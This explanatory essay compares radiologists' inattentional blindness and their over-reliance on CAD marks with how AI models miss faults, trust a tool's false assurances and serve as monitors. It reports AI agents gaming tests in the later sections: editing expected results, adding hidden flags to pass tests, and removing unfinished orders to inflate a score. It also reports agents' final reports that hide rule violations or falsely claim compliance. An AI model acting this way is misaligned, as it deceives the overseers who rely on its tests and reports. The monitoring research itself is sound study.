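On average, expertise does little to stop people from missing unexpected objects. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could be due to chance. In the breast-mass study, the radiologists who noticed the mass averaged 12.8 years of experience, and those who missed it averaged 12.1.

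Hults and colleagues raise the stricter objection that many medical studies may not have measured inattentional blindness. For a miss to count as inattentional blindness, the object has to be completely unexpected, because otherwise people may be devoting some attention to it. Radiologists know that a chest scan can show a breast mass, so some of them may have been looking out for one while they marked nodules. The scan also showed swollen lymph nodes, and radiologists who noticed these could have started searching for other problems. The name of the error makes no difference to the patient, but it can affect the remedy. Tests of attention help predict who will miss a second target, but do little to predict who will miss something unexpected.

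Surprise also limits each person to one useful trial, because people who have seen a gorilla, or answered a question about one, start to look for others. Drew's experiment had one answer from each of 24 radiologists, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 93%. The breast-mass study had more readers but used only one patient's scan, so it can't show how the miss rate varies with the size or position of a mass.

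These experiments also show the unexpected object to every participant, so they measure a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. In the breast-mass study, 2 of the 17 radiologists who answered yes to a direct question about breast cancer had also said that they noticed no other medically relevant findings, so they may have guessed from the question. Asking the same question about a scan without a mass would have shown how often radiologists say yes anyway. A test of AI models can include many such trials, because a model can start each one with no memory of the last.

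## Marks and verdicts supplied by another tool

A cue can also come from software that has already examined the item. In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) marks possible abnormalities on a mammogram. Some automated code reviewers receive a report from a static analyser, a program that checks code for problems without running it. Such a cue is a judgement about one particular item, so it is evidence, as a patient's symptoms are. It can also be wrong, and a reader who trusts it may repeat its mistakes.

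When a tool marks some places, a reader may take the absence of a mark elsewhere as a sign that nothing is wrong there. The makers of mammography CAD intended it only to draw attention to places that a person might overlook. Later experiments have tested whether readers also use it to rule out unmarked places.

### Cancers the software did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without CAD. The marks had not significantly changed the readers' average hit rate or false-alarm rate. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

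The researchers therefore put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the software had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the software's output and recommended further tests for only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers had not expected such a low figure, so they gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the output. These readers recommended further tests for 68% of the women with cancer.

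| Cases | Flagged without CAD | Flagged with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, marked | 13% | 8% |
| Normal, no marks | 12% | 6% |

The readers with CAD flagged fewer cases of every kind, even the correctly marked cancers. Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the CAD group may have been less inclined to flag cases in general. That would not easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding the six that experienced readers judged undetectable, the hit rates for unmarked cancers were 54% without CAD and 33% with it.

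False alarms on unmarked normal cases fell from 12% to 6%, as they would if readers had raised their threshold. If discrimination had stayed the same, that higher threshold would have cut the hit rate for detectable unmarked cancers from 54% to about 39%. The hit rate actually fell to 33%, so a higher threshold could account for most of the loss. The remaining 6 points might reflect a less thorough search, but with so few cancers they could also be due to chance.

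Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have paid less attention to images without marks, or may have noticed an abnormality and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. They had some reason to do so, since very few cancers in the trial had no marks at all. Nobody told them that the software would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about a third in the trial. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion as in the trial.

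A later American study avoided the problem of comparing different readers. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports that Stephen Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with CAD and once without. For cancers diagnosed within a year, the overall hit rate was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. CAD made little difference for cancers the software had marked, where the hit rate was 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it, but for unmarked cancers the rate fell from 37.4% to 30.1% when radiologists used CAD.

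In experiments by Trafton Drew's group and others, people missed more cancers when computer-aided detection (CAD) failed to highlight them than when they had no CAD at all. *The message matters*, a study of how the wording of CAD advice affects cancer detection, cites these experiments and calls the pattern the over-reliance effect.

### How much an unmarked area should reassure

A reader is right to be somewhat reassured when a tool leaves an item unmarked. If the tool's hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, a mark multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5. The absence of a mark multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the share of clean items left unmarked, which is 0.10 / 0.80, or one-eighth. A reader who raises the threshold for reporting a fault in unmarked items is therefore using the tool correctly, but will still miss some faults as a result.

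The same behaviour is a mistake if the tool is worse than the reader believes. With a hit rate of 50%, the absence of a mark lowers the odds only to five-eighths of their previous value (0.50 / 0.80). If the tool doesn't look for a particular fault, it is as likely to leave an item unmarked when the fault is present as when it is absent, so the odds should stay the same. A lung-nodule detector that puts no marks on a chest X-ray provides no information about a broken rib. A clean report from an analyser that checks for memory errors is no reason to think a program handles passwords safely.

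*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* tested how people use figures like these. Radiologists estimated the probability of cancer from a tool's verdict and its false-alarm rate. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the verdict was positive but not when it was negative, which is close to correct. For a tool that catches 90% of cancers, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the multiplier for a positive verdict from 18 to 4.5, but only moves the multiplier for a negative verdict from 0.105 to 0.125. The multiplier for a negative verdict depends mainly on the tool's miss rate, which a user is less likely to know because nobody sees most of the misses.

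### What false marks do

Besides raising false alarms, false marks can distract readers from faults elsewhere. In Poller, Zheng and colleagues' *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (2002), a radiologist read 120 mammograms that contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcium specks. The researchers varied the share of these abnormalities that were marked (50% or 90%) and the number of false marks per image (0.5 or 2). The radiologist had to ignore the marked areas and report anything suspicious elsewhere.

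With no marks on the images, the radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities. With marks, the radiologist found between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, and the rate was lower with two false marks per image than with 0.5. The radiologist was supposed to ignore the marked areas, so they probably didn't miss abnormalities because they had decided to rely on the tool. The marks may have disrupted the search, much as finding one abnormality can disrupt the search for others. But the experiment had only one reader. When 90% of the abnormalities had marks, only about ten were unmarked, and these may have been harder to see than the rest.

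False marks had a different effect in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening had found nothing. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of these 31 mammograms, but it also marked 73 of the 89 normal mammograms. With CAD, the radiologists' hit rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% and their false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 23.9%.

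The d' calculated from these rates was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. On average, the software made the radiologists flag more without making them better at separating cancers from normal images. Across all readings, they caught 58 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. In the City University experiment, by contrast, both rates fell. One likely reason is that 60% of the normal cases there had no marks, compared with 18% here, so the absence of marks reassured readers far more often.

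### Searching before seeing the marks

If marks distort a search, it may help to show them later. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* distinguishes two ways of using newer software for finding nodules in chest X-rays. A "concurrent reader" tool shows its marks from the start, while a "second reader" tool shows them only after the radiologist has finished a normal search.

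*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people missed fewer cancers, with no rise in false alarms, when they searched before seeing the marks. A tool can also hide each mark until the reader asks about that spot. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared this with ordinary marks, using part of the area under a version of the ROC curve that also requires the right location. The average was 0.57 without CAD, 0.62 with marks on request, and no higher than 0.57 with ordinary marks. Marks on request can't point out a place the reader has overlooked, so the improvement must come from better decisions about places the reader had already noticed.

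Warning readers that the tool makes mistakes may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested such warnings on people with no medical training, who looked for four examples of cancer they had learned beforehand. That is a much narrower task than looking for any cancer, and radiologists already know that CAD makes mistakes, so a warning may help them less.

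### Language models that read an analyser's report

Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether language models also accept a tool's mistakes in *Trusting the Tool*. They used pairs of C or C++ functions (self-contained pieces of a program), one with a known vulnerability and the other with the fix. Their own static analyser produced notes on each function's risky operations, such as reading an entry in an array. Lines labelled "holds here" give conditions that the code guarantees before the operation, and lines labelled "concern" give conditions it does not guarantee. The models read the function and the notes, reasoned step by step and answered "vulnerable" or "safe".

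Some of the notes were deliberately false. For vulnerable functions, Liu and Gao replaced the true concerns about the flaw with a false assurance that the missing check was present on a particular line. In one example, that line contained only `return -1;`. For fixed functions, they added a false warning that the check supplied by the fix was missing. A model could refute either claim by reading the code. For comparison, the same models saw true notes about the same operations.

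The study covered 11 model configurations from four companies and 916 pairs of functions in all. These results are for the first four configurations. Two of them, deepseek-flash and deepseek-v4-pro, used extra reasoning before answering.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught: true notes, false assurance | Fixed functions cleared: true notes, false warning |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75%, 64% | 67%, 79% |
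| deepseek-flash | 87%, 90% | 37%, 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97%, 83% | 29%, 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88%, 87% | 31%, 39% |

In the first models tested, only false assurances did harm. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered the hit rates of four of these by 13 to 19 points, with glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 falling the most. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations, and significantly improved it for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash.

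The models' answers suggest why. After a warning, a model typically looked at the operation, found the check and called the warning a false positive. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers and false assurances in 28%. But when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate prompt to check every claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings.

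A change of threshold alone would not produce this pattern, because false assurances and false warnings would then shift verdicts by similar amounts in opposite directions. In Shahriar and colleagues' study, however, bare verdicts of "safe" and "vulnerable" did push most models in both directions, possibly because a bare verdict gives a model no specific claim to check.

### Is the trust in assurances unreasonable?

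The prompt gave the models reason to trust the notes. It described the analysis as "exact for this function's code" but not covering the functions that call it or that it calls. A true guarantee that a check protects an operation is strong evidence against a missing-check flaw there, while a true concern is weaker evidence of one because the calling function may already have performed the check. Even a perfect analyser would raise many concerns about safe code, so it makes sense to investigate them before reporting a vulnerability. The models were still wrong to accept a claim that the code in front of them contradicted, but they may have treated guarantees and concerns differently partly because guarantees are stronger evidence.

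False assurances also look more harmful when compared with true notes than they would compared with no notes. The true notes on a vulnerable function usually pointed to the flaw, so the false assurance removed a valid cue. For deepseek-chat, relevant true notes had raised the hit rate by about 6 points over no notes. That gain was not statistically significant, but if it is real, about half of the model's 11-point fall came from losing that cue.

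Another of Liu and Gao's tests supports this reading. They deleted every "holds here" line, which removed the false assurances, but deepseek-chat still caught no more of the vulnerable functions. The list of operations remained, with no concern noted next to the faulty one. The model may have treated the lack of a concern as a sign that the operation was safe, as radiologists seem to do with an unmarked image, or it may simply have lacked a true concern to point it to the fault. Comparing these results with a run on the same functions without notes would separate these possibilities.

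### Getting a model to check the tool

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make deepseek-chat more sceptical. Relabelling each assurance as a claim "to verify" raised its hit rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this wording because it did best of four on the same functions, and on new functions the hit rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the text of the line a note cited did not help either, even though the text contradicted the false note.

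A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call, given a list of the claims that had failed, reviewed the function. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's hit rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% and left its accuracy with true notes unchanged. The gain for qwen-plus was smaller, from 78% to 84%, and not statistically significant.

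Part of this improvement probably came from a new cue. If the list shows that the code contradicts a claim that a check exists, it describes the flaw almost exactly. During development, the gain was 13 points when Liu and Gao listed the refuted claims and 6 when they removed them without listing them. The method is still useful because it turns a tool's mistake into a lead, but the result doesn't show that the model got better at ignoring bad advice.

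Another method was to ask the model for a verdict before showing it any notes, like asking a radiologist to search before seeing the marks. This was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points on the development set, but it did little against false assurances.

Models are more likely to accept warnings when their task is to write code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models revised their programs in response to an analyser's alerts. About half of the alerts on one test were false alarms. In 83 cases on another test, the analyser objected to a network setting that the task required, and the models removed the setting in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to put the task first. A programmer whose code has to satisfy the analyser has a reason to comply even with a false alert, whereas a reviewer can dismiss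 the alert by explaining why it is wrong.

### When a mark helps

Whether marks help overall depends on how many faults the tool marks, whether the reader would have found them anyway, and how well the reader searches everywhere else. Suppose there are 100 faults, and a reader without the tool finds 60. With the tool, the reader confirms 90% of the marked faults. The table shows how many faults the reader finds in total.

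| Tool | No tool | Searches unmarked areas as before | Finds a third fewer unmarked faults | Checks only the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 50 faults, unrelated to what the reader finds | 60 | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| Marks 50 faults, mostly ones the reader finds anyway | 60 | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| Marks 80 faults, unrelated to what the reader finds | 60 | 84 | 80 | 72 |

In the first row, the reader alone would find 30 of the 50 marked faults and 30 of the 50 unmarked ones. The marks raise the number of marked faults found to 45, so the total can still rise even if the reader finds somewhat fewer of the unmarked ones. In the second row, the reader alone would find 45 of the marked faults and only 15 of the unmarked ones. The tool is as accurate as in the first row, but it adds nothing to what the reader would find alone, so any loss of attention to unmarked areas lowers the total.

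Taplin's results resemble the second row. The radiologists already found most of the cancers that the software would mark without its help, and with CAD they found fewer of those it did not mark.

The third row shows that a good enough tool can help even a reader who only checks its marks. If the reader confirms 90% of the marked faults, the tool has to mark at least 67 of the 100 faults for the reader to find as many as one without the tool. But the reader would still miss every fault of a kind the tool doesn't cover, and the count leaves out false alarms caused by false marks.

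The case in the second row is a real risk when the tool and the reader are both language models, because models with similar training may overlook the same faults. A static analyser works by fixed rules and may be more likely to miss different faults from the reader. To check for overlap, an operator can run the reader on known faults without the tool's output, then compare its hit rate on the faults the tool marks with its hit rate on the rest.

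## AI models that leave out what they were not asked about

Two-thirds of the radiologists marking lung nodules did not report a large breast mass in the same scan. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow instruction has a similar effect on AI models. Each model received the same input twice, once with a request for everything important and once with a request about one thing.

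Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap. A response scores 1 if it reports the critical finding and 0 if it doesn't, and the gap for an item is the open score minus the narrow score. Shin averages the gap only over items where the open score is 1, because an item the model misses even under the open instruction may be too hard for it. The average is the share of findings reported under the open instruction that the model left out under the narrow one.

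Selecting items this way can create a gap by chance. A model that randomly mentions a finding 80% of the time, whatever the instruction, would have a gap of 20%. Giving the open instruction twice would show how much of a gap comes from such inconsistency. The inconsistency matters little when a model reports nearly everything under the open instruction, as in Shin's main experiment.

### Written scans and altered images

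The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of chest scans, which Shin made by combining each of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with each of eight critical findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with pressure building up in the chest). When told to report all clinically significant findings, four models reported the critical finding about 100% of the time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the critical finding in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. A stricter instruction, "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else", reduced the rate to zero for all four.

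The open request is close to a neutral cue and the nodule request is a misdirected one, so comparing them measures how much misdirection reduces detection, which the breast-mass study could not do. For GPT-4o the reduction is 92 percentage points. But the models caught almost every critical finding under the open request, so the experiment can't show how misdirection affects the detection of subtle faults.

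A second experiment was closer to the gorilla studies. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which made 48 pictures. The two instructions were to count the pairs of ribs and to "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial".

| Model | Critical finding reported in nodule work-up | Star reported while counting ribs | Star reported in open description |
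|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the disc while counting either. Haiku reported the star in 19 of 24 pictures under the open instruction and in 12 of those 19 while counting, so its gap for the star is 7 out of 19, or 37%. If this gap came from random inconsistency, Haiku would probably also have reported the star in some pictures only while counting, but there were no such pictures.

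The open instruction in this experiment asks for anything artificial, so it names a category to look for, and that help may explain part of the difference. It also caused false alarms. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 4 of 11 images that had none. Shin calculated d' for the open instruction and found that all four models could tell altered images from unaltered ones. The same calculation is little use for GPT-4o's rib counts, where hits and false alarms were both zero, because answers that mention only ribs don't show what else the model detected.

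Shin later found that the 12 images included two duplicates, a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Leaving these out hardly changed the results.

The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios. When asked for the status of the vehicle ahead, the four models still reported a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. The strict instruction cut this to between 8% and 33%. Shin attributes the weaker effect to these hazards being more striking than the radiology findings, but the two sets also differ in subject and wording.

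### How much the model writes

In another experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule in 24 of the radiology scenarios. With no nodule question, the models reported the critical finding every time. A single question cut reporting to nearly zero. Adding a second and third question did not reduce it further. Haiku's rate rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, while the two OpenAI models stayed at zero.

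Responses averaged 1,770 characters with no nodule question, 189 with one, 435 with two and 1,046 with three. Shin concludes that the range of things a model sets out to report matters more than the number of questions. A model that writes two sentences about a nodule has little room for anything else. But the OpenAI models left out the finding at every length, so having more room is not enough to make a model report it. The experiment also changed the questions and the length together. Keeping the same question and asking for answers of different lengths would test directly whether length matters.

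Two AI judges decided whether each response reported the finding, but they read only its first 1,500 characters, so a warning at the end of a long work-up would have counted as an omission. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the nodule request and had the judges read the full responses. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. The judges' access to the full responses or a change in the models could explain the rise. The new rate is still far below 91%, the share of responses across the four models that contained the work-up the instruction had asked for.

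### More capable models

Shin also gave 24 of the text scenarios to three more capable models. Under the two narrow instructions, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, never reported the critical finding, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in 0% to 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. All three reported it every time under the open instruction.

The GPT-5 result for the ordinary work-up request is based on only nine scenarios. In many of the others, the model used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing. It made no reports in the nine, but the true reporting rate could still be as high as a third.

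Opus 4.8 often broke the strict instruction openly. One of its reports began with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Under a harsher instruction, which forbade any safety warning and treated including one as failing the task, Opus 4.8 still reported the finding in 96% of cases. Greater capability alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also flagship models. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but couldn't confirm this without access to the training.

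### Is the model just following instructions?

The main objection is that a model told to report on a nodule has done its job once it does so. Shin replies that the same is true of people. Viewers miss the gorilla because an experimenter told them to count passes, so following the instruction causes the blindness and is not a competing explanation for it.

This reply doesn't apply to the strict instruction. Nobody told the gorilla viewers to keep quiet about anything else, and the experimenters asked them afterwards whether they had noticed something unusual. A model that obeys "do not mention anything else" may have detected the pneumothorax and left it out. So the strict results measure whether a model will disobey an explicit order when a life may be at risk. Disobeying could save a patient, but it could also disrupt a system in which another program is responsible for the other findings.

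The reply is stronger for the ordinary request, because asking for a detailed work-up of a nodule doesn't forbid mentioning anything else, and a doctor who asked for one would almost certainly want to hear about a collapsed lung. But the finding was already in the description given to the model, which could reasonably assume that whoever supplied the description had read it. A model couldn't reasonably assume the same about an image nobody has examined, but the unexpected object in Shin's image experiment was a harmless star, which someone who wants a rib count may not care about.

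A better test would be an image showing a real disease that the model was not asked about. Shin tried this with ordinary chest X-rays. One model reported an enlarged heart under the open instruction but left it out when asked to count ribs. The test did not give reliable rates because the judges disagreed too often about such findings and the models refused too many of the images.

Shin also argues that obedience makes the danger worse, since a more obedient model will carry out a badly chosen task more completely. That is true of the consequences, but obedience and failed detection call for different remedies. The operator can ask an obedient model a broader question, but this may not be enough if the model has failed to detect the fault.

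### Three ways to lose a fault

A review can fail to flag a fault because the model doesn't detect it, detects it but doesn't report it, or reports it but judges it harmless. Shin's measure doesn't separate the first two. Results under the open instruction show that a model can detect a finding when it is looking for everything, but not whether it detected the finding while working on the nodule. Asking afterwards settles this for people but wouldn't for a model, because the model can reread the input before it answers.

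A model's written reasoning can show that it noticed a problem its answer leaves out. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models images together with requests that had a hidden flaw, such as a reference to an object that wasn't in the picture. When they told GPT-4o to reason before answering, its reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. At least 57% of the flaws it had identified were therefore missing from its answer. Four smaller open models showed almost no such difference, so their failures came earlier, in the reasoning itself.

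Yan and colleagues also asked about the flaw directly, for example whether the object was present. OpenAI's o3 model pointed out 31% of the flaws without being asked, and answered 83% of the direct questions correctly. But every request had a flaw, so a model that always answered that there was one would have scored 100%. Some of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for reporting flaws.

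In other cases, models miss a finding even when asked about it directly. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered no for all 432 X-rays that did. Qwen2.5-VL did so under four different wordings of the question, often describing the sign of a collapsed lung and then denying that it was there. When HuatuoGPT-Vision had to answer in one word, it reported 6% of the pneumothoraces, but it still did little better than chance at telling X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. Shin's measure would exclude all of Qwen2.5-VL's misses, because that model did not report the finding under any wording.

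Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the two models' internal activity, and it could identify the X-rays with a pneumothorax. They conclude that the models represent the finding, though more weakly than they should, and suppress it in the answer. But the probe learned from labelled examples which internal patterns go with a pneumothorax, and the models may never have learned to use those patterns. "Not detecting" can therefore mean that a model never encoded the information, or that it encoded the information but didn't use it.

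Coding agents can ignore even a complete solution to their task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues put such solutions into the agents' working environments. In 97.5% of runs on one test, the model gpt-oss-120b read documentation saying that a command would return the full solution, but it used the command in 0.5% of runs. Engländer and colleagues call this a lack of curiosity, but some agents may instead have recognised the solution and decided that using it would be cheating. The study counted only whether an agent opened or ran the solution, so it could not distinguish an agent that noticed the solution and left it alone from one that never took it in.

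Claude Opus 4.6's verdict on the `git log` step belongs to the third kind, since it described the command and called it routine. Agents do the same when they report on their own conduct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted 177 final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Only two left the violation out completely. Another 49 described the action without calling it a violation, and 60 falsely claimed that the agent had complied. A check for whether the action appears in the report would pass all 49, although a busy reader could easily miss the problem. These proportions may not apply to monitors, because an agent has reasons to present its own actions favourably that an independent reviewer lacks.

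A broader request should help when a model has detected a fault but not reported it. It does little when the model has detected the fault but classified it as normal, because the model then needs an explanation of why the fault matters.

### Adding a reviewer with an open instruction

Shin tested whether a second model could catch critical findings that a model given a narrow task leaves out. GPT-4o mini wrote the nodule report, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked it against the original scan description for missing critical findings. GPT-4o mini alone reported none of the critical findings in 24 scenarios, while the two models together reported all 24.

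On 24 similar descriptions with no critical finding besides the nodule, the second reviewer raised a false alert in three, or 12%. It challenged the report's classification of the nodule in one case and flagged missing reassuring details in the other two. It did not invent an emergency in any of the three. With so few cases, the true rate of false alerts could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

Even a 12% false-alert rate would be high for a busy hospital. If one scan in a hundred contained a critical finding the reviewer wasn't asked about, 10,000 scans would produce 100 correct alerts and about 1,240 false ones. Restricting the reviewer to emergencies might remove most of the false alerts, given what the three false alerts were about, but Shin didn't try this.

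Sonnet 4.6 had already reported nearly all such findings under the open instruction in the main experiment, which makes the perfect recovery less surprising. A harder test with subtler faults should also compare a reviewer that sees the first report with one that doesn't. The first report could distract the reviewer, just as marks made by software can distract a radiologist.

### Replications and newer models

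Nobody appears to have repeated Shin's experiments independently, which matters because the study has only one author. The 64 scenarios also reuse the same eight nodules and eight findings, so they provide less evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. Allowing for this widens the plausible range for GPT-4o's reporting rate from 2–14% to 0–23%. The AI judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested. Removing Haiku's verdicts on its own responses left the main rates unchanged, but no doctor scored the answers.

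Other studies, including some of older models, have found similar omissions with different methods. Gohel's *Your AI can't see gorillas* (February 2025) describes a small trial with the dataset whose graph forms a picture of a gorilla. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both plotted the data and reported averages and correlations without mentioning the pattern. When Gohel uploaded the graph as an image, ChatGPT-4o said the points seemed to form an artistic pattern and Claude said the data looked artificial, but neither recognised a gorilla. Gohel had given them only an open instruction to examine the data, so the trial did not test narrow tasks. The more likely explanation for the omission is that the models wrote code to draw the graph and never looked at the result.

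Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 programmers' questions that contained insecure code. The programmers wanted help with something else, such as stray characters in a file. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models warned about the security problem in only 12.6% to 40% of cases.

A model may also find a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, tested 36 models on everyday hazards the models had not been asked about. The best reached 71% accuracy on image sequences, but top models missed 45% to 55% of the risks over repeated trials. Yuan and colleagues attributed most failures to unstable reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that is right, a single open response is weak evidence of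 what a model can reliably report.

Newer models still have the problem. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. Without a prompt to check, the models detected the false premise 52% of the time on average. Once they had detected it, most could locate it and respond sensibly. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on faulty data from their tools, and all five did worst on faults that produced no error message. When asked for India's current population, three gave the 2011 census figure as current, although the data included the year.

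The largest gap in recent work comes from programming. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real software changes that had each introduced a defect. Programmers fixed these defects a median of 88 days later. Eleven models received the original tasks with no mention of the defects. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the defect, about a quarter of those they completed. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 24.5% of all tasks without the defect.

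When Patel and colleagues described the defect, the models resolved it 91.2% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 14.8%, because there the models also had to complete the original task and foresee a problem in code they were still writing, which is harder than finding one in finished work. Still, most of the defects were easy to fix, so lack of programming skill can't explain much of the gap.

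Prompting the agents to anticipate problems raised Opus 5's score by 11 percentage points, but across the models, such prompts often reduced the share of original tasks completed. Popular ready-made instructions for code review did not raise the score.

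## What naming the fault does for AI monitors and code reviewers

The models that Patel and colleagues tested repaired most defects once somebody described them. But every description was true, so the test couldn't show whether the models would also have reported the described defect in clean code, or overlooked a defect that the description didn't mention. Answering those questions takes both clean items and faults that the prompt leaves out, and few experiments on AI models include both.

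### Six examples of cheating in a monitor's prompt

In the most direct experiment, Zhong and colleagues added six worked examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt. They used runs from ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The original prompt was already a fairly strong cue, since it asked whether the agent had cheated and ruled out any change to the tests.

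In two of the examples, an agent edits a test's expected result. In the other four, it adds code, such as a hidden flag, only to pass particular tests. The prompt included a note that the examples were not exhaustive and an instruction for the monitor to use its own judgement. The figures are averages over runs by three different agents.

| Monitor | Area under the ROC curve, without and with examples | Hit rate at 5% false alarms, without and with examples |
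|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619, 0.684 | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679, 0.712 | 36.3%, 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905, 0.907 | 70.6%, 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967, 0.926 | 86.0%, 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weakest monitors and harmed the strongest. If 50 runs in 1,000 contained cheating, GPT-5.4-mini would catch 43 of them without the examples and 29 with them, with about 48 false alarms in both cases. Neither measure depends on where the operator sets the threshold, so a general shift towards or away from flagging can't explain these changes.

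GPT-4o-mini's improvement would be of little use in practice. Its hit rate was exactly zero, probably because it gave more than 5% of honest runs its highest score, so no threshold could keep false alarms at 5% and still catch anything.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored GPT-5.4-mini on particular kinds of cheating at the expense of its broader reasoning. A misdirected cue would cause this kind of harm, but the experiment doesn't test for it, because they did not score the kinds of cheating in the examples separately from other kinds. If anchoring is the cause, the monitor should do worse only on the other kinds.

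The examples may instead have made honest work look suspicious. One of them shows an agent broadening the code that detects mock objects (stand-ins used in testing), which an honest programmer might also do. If the examples led the monitor to rate such edits as more suspicious, some honest runs would get higher scores. The operator would then need a higher threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, and would catch fewer faults of every kind. The longer prompt could also have changed how the monitor used its scoring scale, for example by leading it to give many runs the same score.

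It is also unclear that the monitor's strength determines whether examples help. GPT-5.4-mini used a high level of reasoning and GPT-5.4-nano used none, so the difference between them could come from the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues tested only one set of examples, which they picked by hand in under ten minutes. The examples also came from the same benchmark as the test, which should have made them more useful than examples of older cheating would be for detecting newer cheating.

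Labelled examples had mixed effects in another test too. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with harmless responses to the same requests. Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised the false-alarm rate from 32% to 48% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but lowered it from 41% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 39% to 29% for Qwen3-14B. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples can reduce misses but often do so by raising false alarms, as a lower threshold for flagging would.

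### Cheating that the prompt does not name

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) scored an unnamed kind of cheating separately. An agent had to check a set of orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise that score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The monitor's prompts named both tricks.

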